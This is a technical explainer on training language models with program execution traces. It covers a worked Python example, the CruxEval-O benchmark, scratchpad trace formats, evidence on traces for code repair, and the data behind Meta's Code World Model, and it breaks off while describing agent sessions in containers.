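# Training language models on execution traces to build program world models

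## What is an execution trace, and what is a belief about code that has not been run?

Language models that write software learn mostly from source code. They can learn a great deal from it without any record of what the code did when it ran, so several research groups have added such records, called execution traces, to the training data. An execution trace lists each line that the computer executed and the values of the program's variables after that line. Meta's Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025, is one of the larger attempts to train on traces. Researchers hope that this training will teach models what programs do and help them make better predictions, including about programs that nobody has run. Whether a model also ends up with sensible degrees of belief about those programs is a separate question. It may seem odd at first, because the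 code and the input already determine the output of most programs.

### A small program and its trace

The following Python function is short enough to work through by hand.

```
def f(n):
    s = 0
    for i in range(n):
        s = (3*s + i) % 7
    return s
```

It takes a whole number n, sets s to 0, and goes round a loop n times while i counts 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n − 1. On each pass it multiplies s by 3, adds i, and keeps the remainder after division by 7 (the % sign). Then it returns s. This is the trace of f(4), in which n stays at 4 throughout:

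| Step | Line executed | i afterwards | s afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s = 0 | none yet | 0 |
| 2 | for i in range(n) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | s = (3*s + i) % 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | for i in range(n) | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | s = (3*s + i) % 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | for i in range(n) | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | s = (3*s + i) % 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | for i in range(n) | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | s = (3*s + i) % 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | for i in range(n), nothing left | 3 | 4 |
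| 11 | return s | 3 | 4 |

Over the four passes through the loop, s takes the values 0, 1, 5 and 4, and f(4) returns 4. The function has four lines under its header, but the run has eleven steps, and a run of f(1000) would have 2,003.

After each step the program is in some state, which consists of the values of its variables and the place it has reached in the code. The place matters because it helps determine what the computer does next. The variables are identical after steps 2 and 3, but in one case the computer goes on to the arithmetic and in the other it goes back to the top of the loop.

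### What the text leaves out

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model to give high probability to each token, given all the tokens before it. Models are ordinarily trained on code in the same way as on prose. A model trained on enough Python files will give high probability to a closing bracket and a colon after "for i in range(n", and will learn indentation, naming habits and common loop structures in the same way. In *CWM*, the report on the Code World Model, the Meta FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) argues that this is not enough, because a programmer has to understand what code does when it runs as well as what it looks like.

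The text of f contains the numbers 0, 3 and 7 but not 1, 5 or 4, which a reader must work out by doing the arithmetic. Next-token training on this text doesn't reward a model for doing that arithmetic, because a line break follows "% 7" whatever the value of s. Some files do include results, such as a test asserting that f(4) equals 4 or a tutorial showing an output beneath an example, but these are mostly final answers without the intermediate steps.

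Maharaj, Saxena and Tamilselvam (2026) acknowledge in *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon*, a survey of ways to model code, that models can learn to approximate some aspects of execution through next-token prediction on text. In early 2024, *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tested twenty models on predicting the output of very short Python functions, and the best open models were right 44% of the time. Two of the models tested, WizardCoder and Phind, were built from Code Llama and trained partly on data produced by OpenAI's GPT models. Both beat Code Llama by more than 20 points on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, but showed no comparable gain in predicting outputs. Among models without that extra training, those better at writing functions also tended to be better at predicting outputs, so the two skills are related, but one can improve a good deal without a similar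 improvement in the other.

### The running program as a world

In machine learning, a world model learns a transition function, which predicts an environment's next state from its current state and an action. Maharaj and colleagues write this as a probability distribution, p(next state | state, action), which allows for environments where the same action can have several results. In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) treats the running program as the environment, the executed statement as the action, and the variables together with the position in the control flow as the state.

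After step 6 of f(4), i is 2 and s is 1. The action is the line s = (3*s + i) % 7, which sets s to (3 × 1 + 2) % 7 = 5. No other next state is possible, so a perfect world model of f would give this one probability 1.

In a model of a robot's surroundings, the actions come from whatever controls the robot, but in a program like f the state determines which line runs next, because it includes the current position in the code. A model that has to follow a program unaided must therefore predict both the next line and its effect, then use that prediction as the starting point for the next one.

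In f, multiplying by 3 and taking the remainder by 7 sends different values of s to different values. A wrong s on the tenth pass therefore means a wrong s on every later pass, unless a second mistake happens to cancel the first. Some other programs can recover from an error. For example, a loop that keeps the largest number seen so far can recover when a still larger number comes along.

### Uncertainty about a settled answer

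The code fully determines the value of f(1000), but someone who has not worked it out still does not know it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two reasons an observer who knows a computer's algorithm may be unsure of its output. The input may depend on a coin toss the observer has not seen. This is empirical uncertainty, which the observer can remove only by looking. Or the observer may know everything relevant but not have had time to think it through, as when the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. This is logical uncertainty, which the observer can reduce by thinking alone. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on reasoners that are part of the world they reason about, defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs.

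A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, and it is easy to form one about f(1000). Anything that f returns after at least one pass is a remainder after division by 7, so it is one of the numbers 0 to 6. A person with no reason to favour any of them would give each a probability of 1/7, or about 14%. Only one of the seven claims can be true, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%, and a person can tell without running the code that giving each claim 50% is a mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues require the same consistency of a good reasoner, using the example of two rival claims about what a program returns for the input 7.

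Now suppose the person thinks for longer. What f does on the next pass depends only on s and on the remainder of i by 7. There are at most 49 combinations of these, so the values must sooner or later repeat. Some algebra shows that they repeat every 42 passes. Since 1000 is 23 × 42 + 34, f(1000) equals f(34), and f(34) is 3. The credence in "f(1000) is 3" has gone from 14% to nearly 100% with no new observation of the world. (It stops short of 100% because people make slips in algebra.)

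Ordinary probability theory does not allow this. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In formal logic, any statement implies every true statement, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies every mathematical truth. A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of every mathematical truth, including each digit of π, as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Inductive Coherence* that a fully coherent set of probabilities gives probability one to the output of every computation that finishes. By that standard, the person's probability of 1/7 was incoherent.

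The usual reply is that the rule describes a reasoner with unlimited time, and that a reasoner with less time needs standards it can meet before the computation finishes. *Logical Induction* collects standards that earlier writers had proposed, and notes that it is unclear what would count as a full solution. One of these standards, calibration, is easy to check from outside. A reasoner is calibrated if, among the claims it holds with probability p, a fraction p turn out to be true. For example, someone is poorly calibrated if things they give a 30% chance come true 80% of the time.

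A person can be perfectly calibrated about f without knowing its output for any particular n. Over any 42 consecutive values of n from 1 upwards, f returns each of its seven possible values exactly six times, so a person who always gave each value a probability of 1/7 would be perfectly calibrated.

### Running, simulating and judging

There are three ways to answer the question "what does f(1000) return?"

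The obvious way to get the answer is to run the program. A Python interpreter gets through the 2,003 steps in well under a millisecond, and the answer is as reliable as the machine. But running a program requires complete code, its dependencies and somewhere safe to execute it. It can also be slow. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for wanting models that predict execution, and cites MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks on which a run can last nine hours. If a program never halts, running it will never produce the answer.

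Simulating the program means working out each state in turn, as an interpreter would, and writing it down on paper or in a model's own output. This works on code that will not run, but the work and the risk of error both grow with the number of steps. If a simulator got 99.9% of steps right, and its errors were independent, it would complete all 2,003 steps of f(1000) without an error about 13% of the time.

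A judgement is an answer reached without working through the program's states. Assigning probability 1/7 to each possible output is a judgement, and so is the argument from repetition, which works equally well for f of a trillion. Judgements can therefore be anything from uninformed guesses to proofs. They are the only option for a program that would run longer than anyone can wait, and credences matter most for them.

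It can be hard to tell whether a language model is simulating a program, using a shortcut or guessing. Many current models can reason at length before they answer, and may do any of these along the way, but the test grades only the final answer. With reasoning switched off, the model has to answer more or less at once. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy in the two modes on 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, with no tools or code execution. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 74.8% of the time with high reasoning and 25.2% with minimum reasoning. The gap was also large for the other two models tested in both modes, though what "high" and "off" mean, and how much computation they allow, varies between providers.

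Some of their cases look much like f. One is a contest program that updates a few running counts for each character of a string, and the models had to predict what it does on a string of five characters and on one of 1,002. Over all 400 cases, the strongest setting scored 93.0% on inputs with shorter runs and 77.0% on those with longer runs. On the longer runs, it scored 65.5% on questions about the program's state partway through a loop and 63.5% on questions about its state just after the loop. A model that tracked every variable correctly through the loop should get the state just after it right about as often as the final output, so the lower score may mean that the model got some outputs right without tracking every variable correctly. This evidence is weak, because the state questions also use altered code and require a stricter answer format, and Chen and colleagues warn that their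 comparisons do not isolate any one cause.

### CruxEval-O

Most work on trace-trained models reports a score on CruxEval-O, the output-prediction half of the benchmark by Gu and colleagues. It has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input, and the model must give the exact return value. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems the model solves in a single attempt.

Gu and colleagues gave Code Llama 34B the name of a method for strings, lists or dictionaries from Python's standard library and asked for a function that used it, with five test inputs, which produced 102,000 functions. They kept only those that a good programmer could run mentally in a minute or so, and drew 800 of these at random. The filter allows no imports, no randomness, no floating-point numbers and no run over two seconds, and in any whole-number operation at least one number must be 3 or less.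 The function f would fail this filter on f(4), because one pass computes 5 % 7.

The difficulty is in following rules exactly, and very little of it comes from arithmetic or length. One problem removes any trailing "a"s from "xxxxaaee", then any trailing "e"s. The string ends in "e", so the first step does nothing and the answer is "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx". In January 2024 GPT-4 scored 63% on the whole set, or 81% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

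The strongest models now get nearly every problem on the test right. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the 684 functions for which they could also make ten new inputs. Both models scored about 99% on the original problems. On the new inputs, Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99% and GPT-5.2 fell to 80%. Gemini 3 Pro got every input right for 97% of the functions, and GPT-5.2 did so for 56%. GPT-5.2's drop could come from familiarity with a public test, or from a difference in how much each model reasons by default, since both were queried at default settings. Models that score 99% on the original problems can have quite different abilities.

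The test still distinguishes between smaller models, which most experiments with traces use. In the same comparison, open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters scored between 12% and 67%. These scores are meaningful only if the model cannot use tools. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Codoku* that a coding agent, a model with access to a shell and an interpreter, can just run the function. They consider the format unsuitable for agents but still useful for models without tools.

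CruxEval-O also excludes runs that end in an error or time out. Spiess and colleagues collected inputs that cause such runs for the same functions, including some that seemed to cause infinite loops, and asked the models what would happen. GPT-5.2 named the right error 15% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 49%.

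## How were language models first taught with traces, and did it help?

In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) made an early attempt to teach a neural network what programs do, without using traces. They gave the network the text of a short Python program and trained it to write the number that the program prints. One of their programs sets j to 8584, adds 920 to it eight times, then adds 1500 and 7567, and prints 25011. The network was given the program and the answer but none of the running totals. For f(4), a training example would consist of the text of f, the input 4 and the answer 4. This is single-step prediction, in which the model gives the return value without any intermediate states.

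The network read each program once, one character at a time, and had a fixed amount of memory. Zaremba and Sutskever therefore used only programs that can be evaluated in a single pass, with no nested loops and only small multipliers. The order of the training examples mattered a great deal. A network that began with easy programs and moved on to harder ones sometimes did worse than one trained on hard programs from the start. The best schedule combined that progression with a random mix of easy and hard programs throughout. A network trained this way learned to add two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. This accuracy was measured with teacher forcing, which means that the network received the correct preceding digits when it predicted each digit of the answer. Zaremba and Sutskever expected lower accuracy if the network had to produce the whole answer unaided.

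### Writing the steps down

By 2021, language models could write short programs but were bad at predicting what such programs return, even for tasks they could solve. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested that this was because a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does a fixed amount of computation before it produces each token. If the next token has to be the answer, the model can do hardly any more computation for f(1000) than for f(4).

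Their remedy was to train a model to write out intermediate results before the answer, in what they called a scratchpad. For programs, the scratchpad is the execution trace. Given the function and a call such as f(4), the model must write the trace out in full, with all the local variables at every step. This is full trace prediction. For the third and fourth passes of f(4), it looks like this:

```
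for i in range(n):     {"n": 4, "s": 1, "i": 2}
s = (3*s + i) % 7      {"n": 4, "s": 5, "i": 2}
for i in range(n):     {"n": 4, "s": 5, "i": 3}
s = (3*s + i) % 7      {"n": 4, "s": 4, "i": 3}
```

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 137 billion parameters on 400 small synthetic programs with loops and conditions. On new programs of the same sort, it was right 41.5% of the time with a scratchpad and 20% without. For real programs, they trained on 374 exercises from MBPP, a set of 1,000 short Python exercises with solutions and tests. The model got 5% of exercises right with the scratchpad and 10% without it, where an exercise counted only if the output was right for all three of its test inputs. When they added programs that the model itself had generated to the training data, accuracy rose with the scratchpad and fell without it, so the scratchpad had probably done worse at first because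 it had too few examples.

### Finding programs to trace

Most code on the internet does not run by itself, because it needs particular files, inputs or packages. In *Code Execution with Pre-trained Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023) instead started from submissions to programming contests. They made small changes to each one, such as replacing a constant, turning "<" into ">", or swapping "break" and "continue", and discarded any altered program that would not run. One submission could supply many different traces. Changing the 7 in f to a 5, for example, makes s take the values 0, 1, 0 and 3 on f(4), instead of 0, 1, 5 and 4.

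The CodeExecutor model had to predict the line number of each line executed and the values of the variables after it ran. It trained first on about nine million one-line programs, then also on 3.4 million variations on the examples in Python's official tutorial, and finally on 2.8 million altered contest programs as well. Keeping some of the easier data in training to the end helped. A version trained on less of the earlier data at each stage ended up getting 8% of tutorial outputs right, compared with 76% for CodeExecutor.

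CodeExecutor predicted the printed output correctly for 48% of contest problems it had not seen, and the complete trace for 33%. Codex, an OpenAI code model, predicted 17% of the outputs correctly, though it had only three worked examples and no training for the task. The gradual schedule contributed little to CodeExecutor's result, since a version that trained on everything at once got 46%. Two programmers checked 50 of CodeExecutor's traces by hand and found that it handled 57 of 60 conditional statements correctly but only 10 of 19 string operations.

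TRACED, a 2023 model by Ding and colleagues, had a coarser target. It learned to predict roughly what kind of value each variable would take, and which lines would run. The following year, two more systems changed the form of the trace itself. NExT, by Ni and colleagues, writes the values into the program as comments and shortens long loops to the first two passes and the last. A trace of f(4) in this style would look roughly like this:

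```
def f(n):                  # n = 4
    s = 0                  # s = 0
    for i in range(n):     # i = 0, 1, ..., 3
        s = (3*s + i) % 7  # s = 0, 1, ..., 4
    return s               # 4
```

NExT gives the model this annotated program as part of its input and trains it to reason from the values to a repair, so the model reads the trace rather than predicting it. SemCoder, by Ding and colleagues, uses a trace written in natural language, such as "On the third pass i is 2 and s is 1, so s becomes 5." Both groups reported gains, and NExT's were in program repair.

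### Line or instruction, and how much to keep

These systems differed in their models, data and tests as well as in their traces, so their scores are hard to compare. Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, compared several forms of trace on the same model. They gathered about 300,000 Python functions and created test inputs for them with a language model and by fuzzing, which generates large numbers of inputs automatically. This gave over 1.5 million runs. They discarded any input that caused an error, so the training data contained no crashes. They then fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each on a different form of trace.

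One choice was the size of a step. Python translates each line of source code into simpler instructions, called bytecode, which pass values to one another through a stack, a pile where each instruction takes from the top and puts its result back. When s is 1 and i is 2, the line s = (3*s + i) % 7 becomes eight instructions:

| Instruction | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|
| load 3 | 3 |
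| load s | 3, 1 |
| multiply | 3 |
| load i | 3, 2 |
| add | 5 |
| load 7 | 5, 7 |
| take the remainder | 5 |
| store in s | nothing (s is now 5) |

(The table leaves out the loop's place marker, which stays at the bottom of the stack throughout.) A line-level trace covers all of this in one step, so the model has to do three arithmetic operations at once. In an instruction-level trace, each step is easy, but there are many more steps.

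The other choice was how much of the run to write down and keep. The full scratchpad is the format of Nye and colleagues. A compact scratchpad records only the variables that have changed:

```
for i in range(n):     {"i": 2}
s = (3*s + i) % 7      {"s": 5}
for i in range(n):     {"i": 3}
s = (3*s + i) % 7      {"s": 4}
```

A model using the compact form has to look back through the trace for anything that has not changed recently, such as n. In the third form, the dynamic scratchpad, there is no history to look back through. The model receives the program and one complete state, and replaces it with the next one:

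```
next line: s = (3*s + i) % 7    n = 4, s = 1, i = 2, loop at its 3rd item
```

becomes

```
next line: for i in range(n)    n = 4, s = 5, i = 2, loop at its 3rd item
```

Only the new state carries over to the next step, so it must include information that could otherwise be worked out from the history, above all how far each loop has got. In f, the value of i shows this, but in a loop over the letters "a", "b", "a", the value "a" could be the first item or the last.

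Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested each version on CruxEval-O and on slightly fewer than 100 MBPP functions with nested loops. They also tried three textbook functions that can run for arbitrarily many steps: a function that counts the steps in a Collatz sequence (halve an even number, or triple an odd one and add 1, and repeat until reaching 1), a four-bit binary counter, and a function that computes Fibonacci numbers.

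| What the model writes | CruxEval-O | MBPP, nested loops | Collatz | Binary counter | Fibonacci |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return value only | 49.3% | 47.3% | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Full scratchpad, by line | 78.7% | 64.5% | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Compact scratchpad, by line | 79.7% | 77.4% | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Dynamic scratchpad, by line | 73.3% | 73.1% | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
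| Dynamic scratchpad, by instruction | 73.5% | 78.5% | no result | no result | no result |

Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.8% on CruxEval-O before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on outputs alone raised its score to 49.3%, and traces added about 30 points more. This brought it close to the 82% that GPT-4 scored when it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

Given a correct state, the dynamic format predicted the next one perfectly 96.3% of the time. The runs it got right on CruxEval-O averaged 8.3 steps, and 96.3% accuracy compounded over 8.3 steps is about 73%, almost exactly its score. Most mistakes in all the formats involved indexing into strings or applying Python's built-in string methods. A model with the earlier steps in its context can look up the character from the last pass and move along by one, whereas the dynamic format makes it count from the beginning every time. Armengol-Estapé and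 colleagues attribute most of the gap of about five points to this.

Finer steps did not help there, because Python picks out a character with a single instruction that cannot be split further. On the MBPP functions, which contain more arithmetic, the instruction-level version beat the line-level one by about five points, but it used about 351 steps per run, compared with 74.

The formats ranked differently on long runs. The longest run that the compact format completed had 479 steps, and the full scratchpad did no better than single-step prediction on Collatz and Fibonacci. Some programs have traces too long for these formats. A trace of f(1000) has 2,003 steps, so even at ten tokens a step it would take about 20,000 tokens, and the models had room for only 8,192. The dynamic format needs room for only the program and one state at a time. With an input of 3038, the binary counter takes 14,055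 steps, and the dynamic model got them all right.

If the model's errors were independent, it would need to get about 99.995% of steps right to have an even chance of completing that run. The same model scored 96.3% on CruxEval-O, so the counter's steps must be far easier. They involve only four true-or-false values and a loop position, with no strings. The model was also tested on only nine inputs, and it failed on 2620, which has a shorter run than the one it completed. The result is good evidence that the format has room for long runs, but weaker evidence of how long a model could follow ordinary code.

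Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also trained versions that could jump up to ten steps ahead, and at each point took the jump the model rated most probable. On Collatz, this also got eight of the nine answers right, though it missed a different input, and it needed only 39% of the steps. On the binary counter, it got one of nine right. A search that could check possible paths against the correct answer solved all nine, so the model did predict the right jumps but did not always rate them most probable.

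### Does it help with writing and repairing code?

Predicting a program's output has limited use when an interpreter can run the program. Researchers hoped, more ambitiously, that a model that had learned what code does would also write and repair it better.

CodeExecutor raised scores on HumanEval by ranking solutions that another model had written. Liu and colleagues had Codex write 200 solutions to each problem, used CodeExecutor to predict each solution's output on the example tests, and ranked the solutions by how closely the predictions matched the expected answers. The share of problems solved by the top-ranked solution rose from 12.5% to 17.9%. CodeExecutor took the place of an interpreter, which would have given the outputs without error.

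Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tested this more directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on general coding examples, either with traces making up 10% of the data or with no traces, and had it write code without writing a trace first. Compact traces raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 56.7% to 58.5%, which is about three of its 164 problems, and on MBPP from 52.2% to 53.0%. Dynamic line-level traces lowered the HumanEval score to 53.7%. They reported no conclusive improvement.

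A larger comparison of formats also found little benefit from traces. Wang, Xie and colleagues (*Do Code Semantics Help?*, 2025) fine-tuned three open models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters on pairs of faulty and corrected programs, then on ordinary code-writing examples. Some versions added a trace to each repair, in the style of NExT, SemCoder, CodeExecutor or a shorter variant of their own. The control used the same repairs without traces. On repairing MBPP programs, only SemCoder's prose format consistently matched or beat the control, by at most 1.4 points. For code generation, they report that training without traces gave the best result in seven of nine comparisons, and they conclude that traces have limited use.

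The scores allow a somewhat more favorable reading of traces, because those seven winners include models trained without repair examples, and the repair examples themselves lowered scores for two of the three models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.7% on MBPP after training on code-writing examples alone and 59.1% when repair examples were added. Models trained on SemCoder's format scored higher than the control with the same repairs and no traces in eight of the nine code-generation comparisons, usually by less than four points, and 6.7 points lower in the ninth. The results are about equally consistent with a small benefit from prose traces and with no benefit, but they rule out a large and reliable one for models of this size.

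Other studies have put real traces, recorded by an interpreter, into the prompt of a model repairing a program, without first training the model on traces. This should be easier, because the model doesn't have to predict the program's states. *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (2025), from JPMorgan's research group, tested this with OpenAI's GPT models. Prompts with traces did not consistently beat prompts with only the error message, and longer traces helped less.

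Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, set out why a trace ought to help. Suppose a test fails because one line of a program is wrong. Write L for the position of that line, τ for the trace, y for the value returned and b for the verdict, pass or fail. The trace determines the returned value, which determines the verdict, and information can only be lost along the way:

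I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the fault is equally likely to be in any of the four lines in the body of f, locating it takes two bits, and the verdict alone supplies at most one. The trace can supply more, but the inequality only covers the information the trace contains, which a model may not be able to use, particularly if the trace is long.

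To test this, Adnan and Kuhn took problems that Qwen2.5 models of four sizes had failed to solve with an initial program and five repairs based on error messages. They gave each problem a new repair loop in which the model also saw its program annotated with values from the failing run, in a style close to NExT's. As a control, they gave the models the same number of fresh attempts without feedback. On BigCodeBench, whose practical tasks call many different libraries, the models solved 299 of 1,014 problems with traces and 227 with fresh attempts. (These are 29.5% and 22.4%, although the paper's abstract gives 26.7% for traces.) On HumanEval, they solved 21 of 40 problems with traces and 20 with fresh attempts. On LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic contest problems, they solved 22 of 449 with traces and 29 with fresh attempts, a difference that could easily be chance.

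With traces, the share of attempts on BigCodeBench that resubmitted exactly the same code fell from 28% to 8%, but many of the new edits also failed. Models solved fewer problems and used more tokens when shown the trace of every failing test than when shown only one trace.

### Why the results differ

The large gains all come from tests in which the model writes out the trace before answering and the answer is the trace's final state. The model can then work out one state at a time and copy its answer from the last one. When Armengol-Estapé and colleagues mixed traces into general training, even the CruxEval-O score rose by just 2.4 points, from 36.4% to 38.8%. The model trained only to write compact traces scored 79.7%. The two set-ups also differ in other ways, including the amount of trace data, but much of the second model's gain seems to come from learning a procedure that it has to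 carry out in writing. Code generation does not require that procedure unless someone asks for it.

The choice of comparison also matters, because measuring only from the starting point would credit traces with gains that mostly had other causes. Wang and colleagues trained several models, including DeepSeek-Coder, whose program repair score rose from 17.7% to 25.4% with code-writing examples alone. Adding repair examples without traces raised it to 39.2%, and the best trace format added another 1.3 points. In Adnan and Kuhn's experiment, a second loop with traces raised overall accuracy on BigCodeBench from 71.9% to 78.4%, but six fresh attempts without any feedback reached 76.8%.

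The benefit that remains after a fair comparison seems to depend on the kind of mistake. If someone types 7 in f where the task called for 9, the trace of f(4) shows s taking a wrong value on the last pass. If they misread the task and write the wrong function, every value in the trace is correct for the program as written, so the trace contains no sign of the problem. Adnan and Kuhn think that solutions to contest problems fail mostly in the second way. They found that traces gave almost no benefit on LiveCodeBench, even when they counted only the public tests, where the model could see the failing input. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because nobody has labelled the causes of the failures.

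Model size may matter too. With traces, all four Qwen models solved between 27% and 33% of the BigCodeBench problems they had failed, while the share solved by fresh attempts fell from 26% for the smallest model, at 7 billion parameters, to 16% for the largest, at 72 billion. Larger models tend to produce the same wrong program when asked again, so new information helps them more. Both studies that found little benefit from training on traces used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and added the traces late, during fine-tuning. The Code World Model, at 32 billion parameters, was trained on traces earlier, and Maharaj and colleagues cite its ablation, a comparison of versions with and without such data, as evidence that the data can improve later coding performance.

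## How do the Code World Model and the neural debugger learn program states?

Meta traced more than 120 million functions to train the Code World Model (CWM), far more than earlier groups had traced for their models. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a finished model on runs of about 300,000 functions. Meta used its traces earlier, in mid-training, a stage on selected data between general pre-training and fine-tuning. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) reused Meta's traces to train models that can jump to a chosen point in a run, or go backwards from a result to an input that could have produced it.

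### From a run to training text

Meta's researchers collected Python functions from online sources and produced inputs for them by fuzzing and by prompting Llama 3 70B, an earlier Meta language model. They then ran the functions on these inputs with a recorder attached to the Python interpreter.

The interpreter keeps a frame for each running function call, which holds the call's local variables (such as n, s and i in f) and the line it has reached. The recorder copies the frame whenever a function starts, a new line is about to run, a function returns, or an error occurs. CWM's training text alternates between states, which are the contents of the frame, and actions, which are the lines of code that run next.

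The text for f(4) starts with the source code of f and of a small function, main, that calls f(4). The trace follows:

```
call    {}                                  def main():
line    {}                                      return f(4)
call    {"n": "4"}                          def f(n):
line    {"n": ".."}                             s = 0
line    {"n": "..", "s": "0"}                   for i in range(n):
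line    {"n": "..", "s": "..", "i": "0"}            s = (3*s + i) % 7
line    {"n": "..", "s": "..", "i": ".."}       for i in range(n):
line    {"n": "..", "s": "..", "i": "1"}            s = (3*s + i) % 7
line    {"n": "..", "s": "1", "i": ".."}        for i in range(n):
line    {"n": "..", "s": "..", "i": "2"}            s = (3*s + i) % 7
line    {"n": "..", "s": "5", "i": ".."}        for i in range(n):
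line    {"n": "..", "s": "..", "i": "3"}            s = (3*s + i) % 7
line    {"n": "..", "s": "4", "i": ".."}        for i in range(n):
line    {"n": "..", "s": "..", "i": ".."}       return s
return                                          return s        "4"
return                                          return f(4)     "4"
```

(The real text has special markers between the columns and in place of the words "call", "line" and "return".) Each row gives the state before its line runs, so the effect of a line appears in the next row. Two dots mean a variable has not changed since the previous row. On the first pass through the loop, the arithmetic gives 0 and s was already 0, so the trace shows only dots. The model still has to work out that the result is 0 to predict those dots.

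CWM's format falls between the full and compact scratchpads that Armengol-Estapé and colleagues compared. Every row names every variable but gives a value only when it changes. The value of n therefore appears once, at the start of f, and the model has to look back for it. On CruxEval functions, a row takes about 23 tokens on average, about half of them for the state. At that rate, the trace of f(1000) would take about 46,000 tokens. CWM can handle at most about 131,000 tokens, or some 5,700 rows. Three in four of its layers can look back only 8,192 tokens, or about 350 rows, so on a long run only the remaining quarter of the layers can read the value of n directly.

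The model learns to predict both the program states and which line runs next. When the loop line comes up for the fifth time in f(4), the model must predict that the loop ends and "return s" runs next. Rahmani calls this dense supervision because the training text has the right answer for every step. Training can therefore correct each step's prediction separately, whereas Zaremba and Sutskever's network learned only from the final output. The format also has a type of row for errors, so a trace can end in a crash. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues had discarded all such runs.

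### Contest programs, real software and prose

Meta's researchers also had Llama 3.1 70B write Python solutions to programming contest problems from the CodeContests collection. They kept 262,000 solutions, balanced between right and wrong ones. Wrong solutions are still useful because their traces correctly record what the programs do. The researchers ran the solutions on the tests that come with the problems and discarded any trace with more than 10,000 executed lines or more than 1 MB of data, which left 33,000 programs and 70,000 traces. This rule would have kept the trace of f(1000) but discarded that of f(5000), which executes 10,003 lines.

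To trace larger software projects, Meta's researchers built over 35,000 Docker images, which package a project with everything it needs to run. For some, a language-model agent read the project's documentation and set up the project until a good number of its tests passed. For others, they reused the instructions that projects keep for GitHub's automatic testing, which are usually accurate because GitHub reports a failure when they are not. They then traced the projects' own tests, on up to four older versions of each project as well as the current one, and ended up with about 70,000 traced commits. (A commit is a saved version of a project.)

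A single test can trigger a long chain of function calls, so the researchers split the recordings into traces of individual functions. When one function called another, they chose at random whether to show the inner function's steps in the same trace or give it a separate trace. The training data therefore include some traces that show an inner function's steps and others that show only its result.

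Meta's *Code World Model (CWM)*, the page accompanying the released model, reports over 200 million traces. This is more than the 120 million functions in the paper, possibly because the page counts several runs of some functions.

Finally, the researchers used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to rewrite traces as step-by-step explanations in prose, producing 75 million natural-language traces of functions and 110,000 of contest programs. They hoped prose would help the Code World Model apply what it had learned to reasoning about code in general. Prose can also skip the repetitive part of a loop or explain what a step achieves. They removed every explanation whose final output was wrong, but this check does not cover the steps in between. For example, an explanation of a loop that keeps the largest number seen so far could give a wrong value halfway and still end with the right one.

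### What the traces leave out

CWM's traces contain only local variables, leaving out global variables and side effects such as writing to a file. Suppose that f also added each value of s to a global list called history, defined outside the function. The trace of f(4) would show that this line ran, but would not show the list. If a later line set a local variable k to the length of history, k would depend on everything that earlier parts of the program had put there. The program would still be deterministic, but a model reading the trace would not have enough information to predict k, and could at best give sensible probabilities to several values.

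The format can also lose information about a value because it stores only the text that Python prints for it. This text is complete for numbers, strings and lists of these. For an object of a programmer's own type, Python prints only the type's name and a memory address unless the programmer has defined more informative text.

Some traces also lack part of the source code, because the researchers did not always include the code of outside libraries. They think this may have taught CWM to fill in missing code. In one example, the prompt stated what a function should return for certain inputs but gave none of its code. CWM wrote a correct trace of a function that adds two numbers, including the lines of the function itself. Since each action is a line of source code, writing the trace of a missing function also means writing the function. In a longer example, the model traced a solution to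 a contest problem and then collected the executed lines into a program. The researchers selected these examples, which do not establish how often the method works.

### Sessions from agents working in containers

The traces record what happens inside a program, but programmers also work at a higher level, editing files, running commands and reading the output. To cover this kind of work, Meta's researchers collected 3 million sessions in which a language model worked as an agent inside the Docker containers. The agent could create, edit and look through files and run shell commands.

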